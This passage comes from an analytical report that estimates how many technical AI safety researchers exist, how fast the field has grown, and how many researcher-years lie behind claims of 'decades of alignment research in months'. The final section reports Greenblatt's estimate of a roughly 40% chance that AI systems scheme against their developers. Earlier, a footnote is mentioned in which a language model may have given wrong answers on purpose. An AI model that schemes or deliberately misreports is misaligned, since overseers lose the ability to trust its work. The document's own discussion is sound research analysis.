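Leech's estimate is the most informative about what McAleese leaves out, because Leech tries to include academics wherever they work. It is 2.2 times the version of McAleese's count in the same table. If that ratio still held in 2025, McAleese's 604 would become about 1,300, a little above the 1,200 that a 100% undercount would give. But Leech's interval is by far the widest, with an upper limit 15 times the lower one, so the ratio deserves little weight.

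80,000 Hours counted only people whose work is aimed directly at existential risk. It left out people still training for such work, engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use, and people doing wider safety or ethics research that helps only indirectly. A commenter objected that this excludes many researchers whose work is "technically indistinguishable" from that of the people it includes. The commenter has a point if the count is to be compared with AI labour, because an experiment contributes the same research whatever the reason for running it.

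80,000 Hours separately estimated that another 770 FTEs worked in support roles, which it rounded to 800. It based this estimate on the ratio of all staff to researchers in AI Watch. The 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the data barely constrain the number. If the central estimate is roughly right, including support staff would have tripled the total of 400.

Before this revision, 80,000 Hours had estimated 300. The increase to 400 came from spending about two days on the estimate instead of three or four hours, and the organisation said it did not represent a notable change in the number of researchers. Reading the two figures as a time series would wrongly suggest that the field had suddenly grown by a third.

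80,000 Hours' more recent *Loss of control*, which cites evidence from as late as May 2026, gives a much higher figure of "a few thousand" people working on major AI risks. It calls McAleese's combined total of 1,100 a possible undercount because he included only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. That description of his count isn't quite accurate, since his lists also include the European AI Office and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

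80,000 Hours does not explain how it arrived at "a few thousand", and the group it describes is broad. Its article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* uses the same phrase for people who work on the most important risks from advanced AI. The risks it describes include small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to bioweapons, the welfare of AI systems and war between great powers. If the total were 3,000 and about 55% did technical work, as in McAleese's lists, there would be about 1,600 technical researchers. The technical share could easily be smaller because the topics are so broad.

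Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader of his newsletter that he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", counting only people who work on misalignment. He based this on his knowledge of the organisations, and was mainly ruling out the higher number. He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, but these had not come out.

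### Choosing a count

The last column of this table treats each figure as an estimate of the current number of full-time technical safety researchers, although several were not meant to be one.

| Source and date | Who or what it covers | Method | Figure | Likely direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2022 | People working directly on existential risk from AI | Geometric mean of three estimates | 400 (200–1,000), three quarters technical | Too low, mainly because it is old |
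| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical staff at 67 active organisations | Estimates from team pages, LinkedIn and output | 604 | Probably too low |
| Arb Research, 2025 | FTEs on individual research agendas | Quick judgements from public information | More than 500 for iterative alignment, 10–50 for unlearning | Too high if added up |
| Finke, January 2026 | Posts and papers from three companies | Language model sorts titles | 378 publications | No headcount; overstates safety's share of staff |
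| Olson, March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four companies | Undisclosed | About 373 | Too high for research at those companies; omits everyone else |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | People working on major AI risks | None given | "A few thousand" | Too high, since it includes non-technical work |
| Silva, November 2026 | Safety papers at ten conferences | Language model sorts titles and abstracts | 1,282 in 2025 | No headcount; grows faster than staff |

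Comparing AI labour with human research requires a count of people that converts directly into researcher-years. McAleese's count is still the best available, because anyone can inspect and correct its rows. The worked examples therefore keep 600 as the baseline. About 900 is a sensible higher alternative, and using it makes the same AI work equal to a third fewer field-years. If a claim also treats post-training as alignment research, the baseline should be above 1,000.

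Olson's share of employees is more useful for judging how much AI companies invest in safety, although a fair comparison would need the same definition of a safety job at each company. Silva's categories and Arb Research's agendas show which subjects get attention better than any total does. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's safety papers, which no headcount by organisation would show. Silva's percentages track the spread of safety research through academic machine learning better than the number of papers does, because they remove the effect of the conferences' growth.

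80,000 Hours made its broad estimates to help people decide what to work on, which doesn't require much precision. It noted in 2022 that going from 300 to 400 people still left the field highly neglected and didn't seem likely to change anyone's decision. The headcount matters much more when converting a claim like "decades of alignment research in months" into field-years.

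## Growth of the workforce and the total work done so far

McAleese's figure of 600 dates from September 2025, so it is fifteen months old as of December 2026. Updating it requires a growth rate. The same rate helps estimate the total research the field has done, because the faster the field grew to its current size, the fewer people it had in earlier years.

### Three growth rates

In 2022, McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical researchers since 2000 and got growth of 28% a year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports 21% from a similar fit for 2010 to 2025. McAleese's two rounded headcounts, 300 and then 600 three years later, imply growth of 26% a year (1.26³ ≈ 2).

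The fall from 28% to 21% probably comes mostly from a change in McAleese's assumptions rather than from a slowdown. McAleese first assumed that each organisation's staff had grown in a straight line, and later that it had stayed constant since the organisation's founding.

Under the 2025 assumption, the totals are 50 FTEs for 2010, 56 for 2015, 154 for 2020, 386 for 2022 and 604 for 2025. Fitting an exponential curve to the yearly totals reproduces the published growth rate of 21% a year. But the early totals are too high, which makes the fitted growth rate too low. One reader who was around in 2015 would have guessed that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI then.

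The assumption also leaves out all growth within organisations, so the field can grow in the series only when someone founds a new group. Anthropic, for example, enters in 2021 with 40 safety researchers and still has 40 in 2025. The average organisation shrinks from 17 people in 2010 to 9 in 2025, which is hard to believe of a field that was attracting more money and interest.

If we instead assume that staff numbers grew in a straight line, the same 2025 table gives growth of about 31% a year. That is probably too high, because it implies only about 130 researchers in 2022, whereas McAleese counted 277 at the time. Assuming constant staff implies 386. McAleese's count is roughly midway between these two estimates, so the true growth rate is probably between 21% and 31%.

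| Basis | Period | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 model, straight-line build-up | 2000–2022 | 28% |
| 2025 model, constant staff | 2010–2025 | 21% |
| 2025 table with a straight-line build-up | 2010–2025 | about 31% |
| Rounded counts, 300 to 600 | 2022–2025 | 26% |
| Unrounded counts, 277 to 604 | 2022–2025 | 30% |
| Unrounded counts, if the 2022 count had included 117 more people | 2022–2025 | 15% |

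Comparing the two counts directly avoids guesses about the distant past, but it overstates growth because the second list was more thorough. To correct for this, the last row of the table adds to the 2022 count the seventeen groups that existed then but appeared only in the 2025 count. It adds them at their 2025 size, which is too large, so 15% is close to a lower limit on growth.

Other estimates are similar. Arb Research put the field's growth at around 20% a year. Ryan Kidd of MATS has said 25%, according to Roger Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), but Kidd used McAleese's data, so his figure isn't independent support. A range of 21–26% seems reasonable for most purposes. AI capabilities research may be growing faster than even the top of that range, since a reader of the 2025 count put its growth at 30–40% a year.

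McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He counted 604, so the prediction was 20% too low. The error came mostly from a low starting point rather than the growth rate. The list of organisations behind the model added up to 237 people, not the actual count of 277, and the fitted curve was lower still, at about 200 in 2022. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have given about 580, only 4% short.

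### The workforce in December 2026

The technical field probably had about 750 to 800 FTEs in December 2026 on McAleese's criteria. This estimate extrapolates from 600 FTEs fifteen months earlier, which grows to about 760 at 21% annual growth and about 800 at 26%. Starting from the higher baseline of 900 would give about 1,150 to 1,200.

A proper count may replace the existing one. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) was written by a contractor who spent several weeks that spring listing every AI safety organisation for MATS, with its headcount and spending, and who expected MATS to publish the results later in the year. The notes also describe some problems with counting people. One funder appeared in a senior position at four organisations, and the contractor, who was working on AI safety at the time, did not appear at any.

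Until then, the extrapolation can only be checked against scattered evidence on hiring and training. METR had 31 FTEs in McAleese's table. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, gives a figure of 35 staff in August 2026. That is 13% growth in eleven months, whereas at the field-wide rates METR would have grown to 37 or 38. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said she would like a team many times larger and could raise the money for it, but she couldn't find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000.

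One organisation is weak evidence, especially as the 35 may include staff who don't do research, but other employers describe the same difficulty. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Organisations therefore hired only the few applicants who needed little supervision. AI tools made this worse by raising the standard that new hires had to meet.

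Training programmes have grown much faster than METR. MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in its *Summer 2022* cohort and 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its *Summer 2026* cohort, so the number of fellows grew by 40% a year. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, so its annual intake may grow faster than its cohort size.

Demand for places has grown even faster. Dearnaley quotes Kidd as saying that applications to MATS multiply by 1.4 to 1.7 each year. A separate programme, MARS, had 319 applicants for January 2025 and 658 for December. An analysis of admissions by MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its roughly 120 places in summer 2026. These applications can't be counted as researcher-years, and roughly 17 in 18 of the summer 2026 applicants did not get a place.

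Fellows can still add noticeably to the headcount. A cohort of 120 working full-time for twelve weeks supplies about 28 researcher-years. MATS (2026) said in its announcement for autumn 2026 that over 80% of fellows receive an extension of six to twelve months. If 96 of the 120 stayed for six more months, they would supply another 48 researcher-years. In total, the cohort could contribute about 76 researcher-years, nearly four times the 20 FTEs that McAleese attributed to MATS for a whole year. The technical contribution would be smaller, because some fellows work on policy and because MATS says elsewhere that 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension receive one, not 80% of all fellows.

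A rough estimate of how many MATS alumni work in the field is another reason to think that the baseline, McAleese's count of 600 technical FTEs, was too low. MATS had 527 alumni by May 2026, and it reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. If the same share held for all 527, that would be about 395 people, equal to two thirds of McAleese's entire technical count. Some of them work outside technical research or started after September 2025. The share may also be somewhat too high if it relies on what alumni report, since the analysis by MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey attracted mostly engaged and successful people. Still, it would be surprising if two thirds of the field had come through one programme.

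Job advertisements suggest faster growth, but they cover far more than research. LinkedIn's chief executive said vacancies related to AI safety had risen by 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). The article's examples include analysts who enforce company rules on child safety and a manager of compliance programmes. Vacancies also rise when employers can't fill them, so Barnes's trouble finding staff would raise this figure even as it held down METR's headcount.

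This evidence fits 750 to 800 reasonably well, though more people are entering at junior levels and fewer experienced people are available than the extrapolation assumes. More funding could raise the number. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes its spring 2026 survey as a snapshot from just before an "incoming flood of 2026 funding".

Whether more money would help the field grow depends on what limits its growth. Dearnaley thinks training programmes lack funding rather than good applicants or mentors, and would like the field to grow by 50% a year, as some technology start-ups do. Barnes thinks her organisation lacks people rather than money. Both could easily be right, because a grant can pay for another hundred fellows within months, but researchers with ten years' experience can't be trained that quickly.

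Experienced people could also move into alignment from other work. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How much technical talent is there?* that 403 consultancies employed about 1,100 people with the skills for machine-learning research (80% confidence interval of about 250 to 3,200). That is almost twice McAleese's technical count. Eight firms did a three-day trial on a safety task, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation. Even the very competent firms preferred an outside expert, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction. Hiring these firms would therefore add labour quickly but take up more of the time of experts, who are already the scarcest people in the field.

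### How much work the field has done

If the field has always grown at the same rate, its present size and that rate are enough to work out the total. Suppose it has N researchers now and grows by a fraction g each year. One year ago it had N / (1 + g) researchers, two years ago N / (1 + g)², and so on. Adding up the work done at every moment in the past gives

total researcher-years ≈ N / ln(1 + g),

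where ln is the natural logarithm. With N = 600, the total is about 3,100 researcher-years at 21% growth and 2,600 at 26%.

At 26% a year, the field doubles every three years. It grew from 300 to 600 people in the last three years, adding about 1,300 researcher-years of work. The three years before that added half as much, 650, the three before those 325, and so on. The total is 2,600 researcher-years.

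Half of all technical safety research would therefore have been done after September 2022, or 44% if the field grew 21% a year. All the research done so far equals only 4.3 to 5.2 years of work by the field at its 2025 size, even though some of its organisations are more than 20 years old.

The formula assumes smooth growth, which no real field has. McAleese's table allows a check without that assumption. Multiplying each organisation's staff by its age and adding the results gives 2,857 researcher-years if an organisation founded in 2021 counts as four years old in 2025, and 3,486 if it counts as five. Since the count took place in September and organisations start at all times of year, exact ages would give a total nearer the lower figure, at around 3,000.

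That is close to the formula's 3,100, but the agreement does little to confirm either figure, because the table sum relies on the same constant-staff assumption that produced the formula's 21% growth rate. Both totals are probably too high. Google DeepMind alone contributes 450 researcher-years to the lower sum. Google DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, the only three groups in the table that already existed in 2010, together make up 31% of that sum.

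The sum would be much lower if the organisations grew gradually. An organisation that grows in a straight line from nothing to 40 people averages 20, so it supplies half as many researcher-years as one that always had 40. Assuming straight-line growth for every row gives a total of about 1,430 to 2,060 researcher-years, depending on how one counts the first and last years. As McAleese noted, organisations often grow quickly at first and then level off, which would put them between constant size and straight-line growth.

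The 2022 count falls about halfway between what the two assumptions imply for that year, so the total may well fall about halfway between their sums, at roughly 2,100 to 2,800 researcher-years. The formula's result of 2,600 at 26% growth is within that range. A fair estimate for technical safety research up to September 2025 is therefore 2,600 to 3,100 researcher-years, and the lower end is more likely if McAleese's headcount is right.

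But if he missed the same share of people in every year, the total rises in proportion. With 900 FTEs in 2025, it would be about 3,900 to 4,700 researcher-years. Extending the count of 600 to December 2026 adds roughly 900 researcher-years, which brings the total to about 3,500 to 4,000. Those fifteen months would account for more than a fifth of that total.

Because most of the total work done so far is recent, a change in growth affects the headcount much sooner than the total. Dearnaley calculates that five years of 50% annual growth would multiply the headcount by more than seven but the cumulative work by only four.

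### A much wider estimate

In March 2026, Dearnaley estimated a far higher total of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a midpoint of about 10,000. He wanted to judge how hard alignment is by comparing the work done so far with what other large problems had needed. He used estimates of 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over 200 years for steam engine safety, and 3.3 to 3.7 million for the Apollo programme and the rocketry before it. Because those two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, a rough figure for alignment is good enough for this comparison.

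Dearnaley deliberately used a wider definition than McAleese's. It covers safety and alignment work since 2001 by independent researchers and by staff at universities, companies, government institutes and non-profits. Anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety counts in proportion to that time. This includes many part-time academics whom McAleese's lists miss. He also added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research on how language models learn, because safety researchers need it as steam engineers needed thermodynamics.

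In principle, this rule suits a comparison with AI labour better than McAleese's does. But the numbers are weak, because Dearnaley got them by asking language models for estimates.

| Model and material | Who counts | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | McAleese's stricter criteria | 5,000–7,500 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, mainly McAleese's data | Wider rule | 3,500–7,900 |
| Claude 4.6, mainly McAleese's data | Wider rule | 3,800–12,600 |
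| Claude Opus with further research, first estimate | Wider rule | 4,500–12,000 |
| Claude Opus with further research, second estimate | Wider rule | 5,300–8,700 |
| ChatGPT with further research, first estimate | Wider rule | 9,000–23,000 |
| ChatGPT with further research, second estimate | Wider rule | 12,000–26,000 |

Dearnaley took the lowest and highest figures under the wider rule, added the work on learning theory, and used the geometric mean as the midpoint. The models' estimates differed mostly in how far they scaled up McAleese's numbers to account for the people McAleese had left out. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the difference, and in a footnote he considered whether one model was giving wrong answers on purpose.

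The estimates are also inconsistent with each other. A wider rule can only add people, so its total can't be smaller than the strict rule's. But three of the six ranges under a wider rule start below 5,000, the bottom of the strict rule's range.

The strict range is supposed to follow McAleese's criteria, so it can be checked against his technical table. That table gives at most 3,486 researcher-years, even with the assumption that inflates the early years. Another six months, to March 2026, would add about 320, for a total of about 3,800. The bottom of the strict range is almost a third higher than that total, and the top is about twice as high.

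Policy and governance staff could explain the gap. The same calculation for McAleese's non-technical table gives between 2,375 and 2,864 researcher-years. Together, the two tables give between 5,232 and 6,350, which is within the range of 5,000 to 7,500. Claude Opus may have counted everyone on both lists. If so, its figure is a reasonable total for AI safety as a whole, assuming constant staff numbers, but much too high for technical research.

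The same formula gives the workforce that each of the wider totals would require. With growth of 21–26%, a total of 10,000 person-years by March 2026 would require about 1,900 to 2,300 FTEs at that date, around three times the number McAleese's count implies. That is conceivable if the figure includes policy work, part-time academics and the company teams that train models to follow instructions. A total of 27,000 would require 5,100 to 6,200 FTEs, which is hard to reconcile with any of the published headcounts. The bottom of the range, 3,600, would require only about 700 to 800, which a moderate undercount by McAleese would explain.

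## What "decades of alignment research" can mean

"Two decades of alignment research" could mean at least four things. It could mean the work the field has done over the past twenty years, the work its present staff would do in twenty years, or the work the field will do over the next twenty years if it keeps growing. These three are amounts of work, and the largest is about 45 times the smallest. The phrase could also describe a chain of dependent steps that takes twenty years to complete however many people work on it, so headcount doesn't help measure its length.

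### Three amounts of work

Twenty years at a fixed headcount is the easiest interpretation to calculate. With 600 full-time researchers, that is 600 × 20 = 12,000 researcher-years, or twenty field-years.

The past twenty years contain much less work, because the field was small for most of them. For a field that has N researchers now and has grown by a fraction g each year, the formula for its total work needs only one more factor to cover just the past T years:

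past work = N × (1 − (1 + g)^−T) / ln(1 + g).

With 600 researchers and growth of 21% a year, the past twenty years come to about 3,100 researcher-years. That is nearly the total for the field's whole history, because steady growth at this rate implies that only about 13 people worked on the subject twenty years ago.

If the growth continues, the field will have N × (1 + g)^t researchers in t years' time, and the next T years add up to

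future work = N × ((1 + g)^T − 1) / ln(1 + g).

If the field grew 21% a year, it would be about 45 times as large after twenty years. The total work over those twenty years would be 600 × (45.3 − 1) / 0.191, or about 139,000 researcher-years.

| Meaning | One decade (researcher-years) | Two decades (researcher-years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work done in the past | 2,700 | 3,100 |
| Work by 600 people | 6,000 | 12,000 |
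| Future work with 21% annual growth | 18,000 | 139,000 |

If "decades of alignment research" refers to past work, counting two decades instead of one adds only about 400 researcher-years, so the plural hardly matters. It matters a great deal if the phrase refers to future work, because a growing field would do almost eight times as much work in two decades as in one.

The 139,000 figure is the least reliable of the three. It implies about 27,000 technical safety researchers in 2045, more than twice the entire workforce of the four AI companies in Olson's column. More than half of the work would fall in the last four years, when the size of the field is hardest to predict. The total would be 261,000 if the field grew by 26% a year, and 58,000 if it grew by 21% a year for ten years and then stopped growing. The estimate of past work is much less sensitive to the growth rate, falling only from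 3,100 to 2,600 if growth was 26%.

Still, a growing field is the right comparison for estimating how many years of waiting AI would save, since the field wouldn't have stayed at 600 people without AI. For most other purposes a fixed headcount seems better, because it depends on only one uncertain number. It is probably also closest to what people picture when they hear "twenty years of research", which is twenty times this year's work.

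### How many AI workers it would take

To finish in six months, an AI workforce needs two workers for every researcher-year of work, assuming that each AI worker does as much as one human in the same time. Fewer workers are needed if they are faster. A worker at 40 times human speed does 20 researcher-years of work in six months.

| Meaning of "two decades" | AI workers needed for six months at human speed | AI workers needed at 40 times human speed |
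| --- | --- | --- |
| Work done in the past | 6,200 | about 150 |
| Work by 600 people | 24,000 | 600 |
| Future work with 21% annual growth | 279,000 | about 7,000 |
| Twenty years of dependent steps | No number is enough | As few as one |

Doing a decade of research in six months would take about 5,400, 12,000 or 36,000 workers at human speed, depending on which of the three amounts of work is used. If each step depended on the one before it, the workers would need to be 20 times as fast as humans.

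"Months" is also vague. Completing 12,000 researcher-years takes about 13,000 AI workers if they have eleven months and 72,000 if they have two. Counting the human researchers' own work towards the total matters less. In six months, 600 people do 300 researcher-years of work, so including them would lower the requirement from 24,000 AI workers to 23,400.

As in the five-step project, extra workers don't shorten a chain of dependent steps. A single worker 40 times as fast as a human could finish twenty years of such steps in six months, but only if none of them involved waiting for experiments.

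Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. He argues that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments side by side, but shortening each experiment takes a technological advance, such as faster chips.

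Even a little waiting greatly increases the speed AI workers need. If 1% of the twenty years consists of computer runs that nobody can shorten, those runs take up about ten weeks of the six months. The AI must then do the remaining 19.8 years of work in about sixteen weeks, which requires 66 times human speed. If the runs make up 2% of the time, the AI must work at almost 200 times human speed. At 2.5%, the runs fill the whole six months, and the AI can't finish in time however fast it thinks.

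If each training run takes two hours, about the longest in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, an AI can do at most about 2,200 runs one after another in six months, even if it needs no time to think between them. Humans doing the same number over twenty years would average about two a week. If a line of research would have taken humans three such runs a week for twenty years, each dependent on the last, the AI could not finish it in six months unless it found a way to skip or shorten some of them.

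So "decades in months" is a much stronger claim if it refers to dependent steps than if it refers to the amount of work. A company with good enough AI systems could supply 12,000 researcher-years by buying enough computing power, but it couldn't get through twenty years of experiments the same way if each one depended on the results of the one before.

### If the baseline is wrong

All three amounts of work are proportional to the size of the human field. The 600 figure could be too low, and some people who make these claims may have a different number in mind. McAleese's rounded count for 2022 was 300. If the 2025 count of 600 is only half the true number, the true number is 1,200. 80,000 Hours' "a few thousand" could mean 3,000, although it includes non-technical work.

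The AI workforce needed to do "two decades of alignment research" in six months changes as follows, if growth is 21% a year in every case:

| Human researchers | To match past work | To match twenty years at a fixed headcount | To match future work with growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 3,100 | 12,000 | 139,000 |
| 600 | 6,200 | 24,000 | 279,000 |
| 1,200 | 12,300 | 48,000 | 557,000 |
| 3,000 | 30,800 | 120,000 | 1.39 million |

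A promise of "decades of alignment research" is bigger if the human field is larger. Someone who promises twenty years of the field's work in six months is promising five times as much if they believe the field has 3,000 people rather than 600. The uncertainty about what the phrase means is greater than the uncertainty about the field's size. With 600 researchers, the largest requirement is 45 times the smallest, while the highest baseline in the table is only ten times the lowest.

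The effect runs the other way when the amount of AI labour is fixed. Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 24,000 human-equivalent AI workers for six months. They supply 12,000 researcher-years whatever the size of the human field, but a larger field would have done that much work sooner. The number of years that a growing field would need to do W researcher-years of work is

T = ln(1 + W × ln(1 + g) / N) / ln(1 + g),

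which is the formula for future work solved for T.

| Human researchers | Years needed at a fixed headcount | Years needed with 21% annual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 40 | 11.3 |
| 600 | 20 | 8.2 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 3.0 |

The company could truthfully advertise the same AI work as anything from three to forty years of research, depending on the baseline and on whether the human field would have grown. With the baseline of 600, it could also say that its AI had done nearly four times as much work as the field had in its entire history.

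An undercount of human researchers therefore makes AI labour look larger in field-years. McAleese's count is more likely to be too low than too high, so field-years based on it probably overstate the AI's contribution somewhat. An old count has the same effect if the field has since grown. If the field had grown to between 750 and 800 people by December 2026, the company's 12,000 researcher-years would be 15 or 16 field-years, not 20.

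### How people word these claims

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered what would happen if AI let people do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". He was writing about AI research in general, and didn't say how many researchers' work he meant or whether the decade was a past or a future one. The speed-up he described ranges from tenfold (a decade in a year) to 120-fold (a decade in a month). The same speed-up in alignment research could require anywhere from 2,700 AI workers for a year to about 216,000 for a month.

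Fortune (2025) inferred from the essay's title that Altman expected a slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff (the process in which AI begins to improve itself). A decade of research in a month doesn't sound slow, so Altman evidently wasn't committing to a particular pace in that sentence.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts which kinds of AI research will speed up first, and it comes closer to a definition. It explains a tenfold speed-up as making "the progress a field would make in 10 years with current tools" in one year. The words "with current tools" are useful because they imply that the humans in the comparison keep the AI assistants they already have. But they don't settle whether the field would grow during the ten years. For alignment, those ten years would amount to 6,000 researcher-years without growth and 18,000 with it.

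One of the forecast's scenarios also suggests that the phrase refers to past research. In it, a tenfold speed-up of research on AI capabilities produces jumps in one year "comparable to those between 2015-2025". The equivalent for alignment would be the past decade's work, or about 2,700 researcher-years. A more exact definition wasn't necessary for the forecast, since its author chose the factor of ten arbitrarily and expected roughly the same conclusions for any factor between 2 and 30. But it is necessary for working out how much AI labour a tenfold speed-up requires.

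Smaller speed-ups are less ambiguous. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives the example of AI that could "speed up research by >3x". A threefold speed-up lasting a year would produce three years of research. The field did about 1,400 researcher-years of work in the past three years, and in the next three it would do 1,800 with a constant 600 people or 2,400 with 21% growth. The largest figure is less than twice the smallest, because the field doesn't change much in three years.

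With a speed-up this small, however, the humans' own contribution matters. If total output triples, 600 people still do a third of the work, and the AI has to do as much as another 1,200 people. If the AI instead adds three years' worth of work on top of what the humans do, it has to do as much as 1,800 people.

An explanation of how the speed-up would happen sometimes narrows what the claim can mean. Wen and colleagues wrote of compressing months into hours with thousands of agents working in parallel, so their claim makes sense only for an amount of work, not for steps that must be done in order.

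Some claims are about progress rather than the amount of research done. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks once described a threshold at which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In an April 2026 update to its web page on the policy, Anthropic (2023) acknowledged that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic said it had intended the first meaning.

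Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now defines doubled progress as achieving in one year what would take two years "at baseline". If the computing power used in AI training and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple every year, the combined gain is 9× a year. Doubled progress would then mean a gain of about 81× (9 × 9) in one year. A footnote adds that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

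The newer version also changes the baseline for the speed-up. The earlier wording used the pace of 2018 to 2024. The July 2026 version requires AI capabilities to improve at double the rate the company would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This is a sensible precaution, because comparing only with the past would credit AI with ordinary acceleration.

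Alignment research has no agreed measure like the 9× in Anthropic's example, so a promise of "twenty years of alignment progress" is even harder to check than one of twenty years of alignment research.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional AI company, has the clearest wording. It uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up the company's research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The comparison is with the same company at the same time, so it is closest to a fixed headcount. The multiplier also includes the time that experiments take.

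The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms. When it reaches 10, the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Its overall AI progress is only about five times as fast as normal, because its computing power still grows at the usual rate. So a "year" of one kind of progress can amount to much less than a year of overall progress.

Later in the scenario, hundreds of thousands of AI copies think at about 50 times human speed, so that "a year passes every week" within the group. The company also makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, which means as much as it would have made in a year without AI. This second figure measures the company's research progress rather than how fast the copies think.

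Kokotajlo and colleagues also warn that a multiplier describes only relative speed. If research at ordinary speed would hit hard limits after five to ten years, a 100-fold speed-up would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. After that, the AI could keep supplying researcher-years at the same rate, but each would bring less progress than people associate with a year of research.

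## Published compression claims measured against the baseline

People who predict large amounts of automated alignment research rarely say how many AI workers they expect or how much of the work would go to alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave both numbers in a comment on *The Problem*, a 2025 essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) arguing that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. His numbers work out to about 417 field-years of alignment research in six months. Other estimates, based on the computing capacity AI companies already have, range from less than one field-year to tens of thousands.

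### Ten thousand experts for 25 years

Greenblatt imagined an AI company at the moment it hands its research over to AI systems. He guessed that the systems would supply about 3 million labour-years per calendar year, that each copy would run at 50 times human speed, and that the company would spend 20% of its resources on the alignment and safety of future models. This would give about 8 years of work from 10,000 top human experts in two months, and 25 years in six months.

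The 3 million already includes the speed. At 50 times human speed, 60,000 copies are enough to supply 3 million labour-years a year, and a fifth of them is 12,000, which Greenblatt seems to have rounded to 10,000. Each copy gets through 25 years of work in six months, so the total is

10,000 people × 25 years = 250,000 researcher-years.

Without the rounding, the six-month total would be 300,000. If the 3 million did not already include the 50-fold speed, the total would be 15 million, 60 times what he wrote.

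| Compared with | Two months (83,000 researcher-years) | Six months (250,000 researcher-years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A year's work by 600 people | 139 times | 417 times |
| All technical safety research up to September 2025 (3,100 researcher-years) | 27 times | 81 times |
| Dearnaley's midpoint for all past work (10,000 person-years) | 8 times | 25 times |
| Time a field of 600 would need if it grew 21% a year | 17 years | 23 years |

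Greenblatt's 25 years assume an imaginary field of 10,000 people, about as many as the four companies in Olson's column employ in total. The real field has 600 people on the strict count, and at that size it would need 417 years to do the same work, almost 17 times as long. A reader who applied his "25 years" to the real field would picture 15,000 researcher-years and miss 94% of the work he meant. The 23 years in the last row are close to his 25 only by coincidence, because they assume that the human field keeps growing until it has about 48,000 people.

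Greenblatt's phrasing, unlike the 417 figure, shows that each copy could do 25 years of sequential thinking, not 417. He noted that each of these researcher-years would come with fairly little computing power, which would hurt purely conceptual or theoretical work least.

He also specified top experts, whereas the baseline counts a fellow in the first month of a training programme as a full researcher. His 250,000 researcher-years would equal about 1,250 field-years if a top expert does as much as three average members of the field, but nobody has measured that ratio.

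### What the estimate takes for granted

Greenblatt's scenario begins with AI systems that are almost perfectly aligned with what the company wants. They outperform top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields, and they try hard to do the right thing even on open-ended tasks with results that are hard to check. They aren't much more capable than that. With such systems, he thought things would probably go well unless AI progress was very fast or alignment was very difficult, perhaps because it needed a lot of computing power.

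A member of MIRI who had worked on the essay replied that this begged the question. If the hard part is building AI systems that are able to do expert alignment research and safe to trust with it, a scenario that starts with such systems leaves that part out. Methods that work on current models may not work on autonomous researchers. The MIRI member also asked why an AI able to do difficult conceptual work wouldn't already be dangerous in the ways people fear from a superintelligence.

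Greenblatt accepted that the starting condition might never hold. He put the chance of such systems scheming against their developers at roughly 40% if nobody made a particular effort to prevent it, and thought companies were unlikely to get the rest of the required alignment by default. But he saw no strong argument that ordinary experimental work would fail at this level of ability. The dispute is about how likely anyone is to receive the 250,000 researcher-years, not about the arithmetic, and a reader who shares MIRI's view has reason to give them very little weight.

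The two also disagreed about how much time there would be. The MIRI member suspected that a long period with AI at roughly this level would require either a deliberate pause or some technical wall. Greenblatt expected neither, but found it plausible that AI progress would be slow enough to leave more than six months to a year in which AI systems were at least very helpful for safety work.

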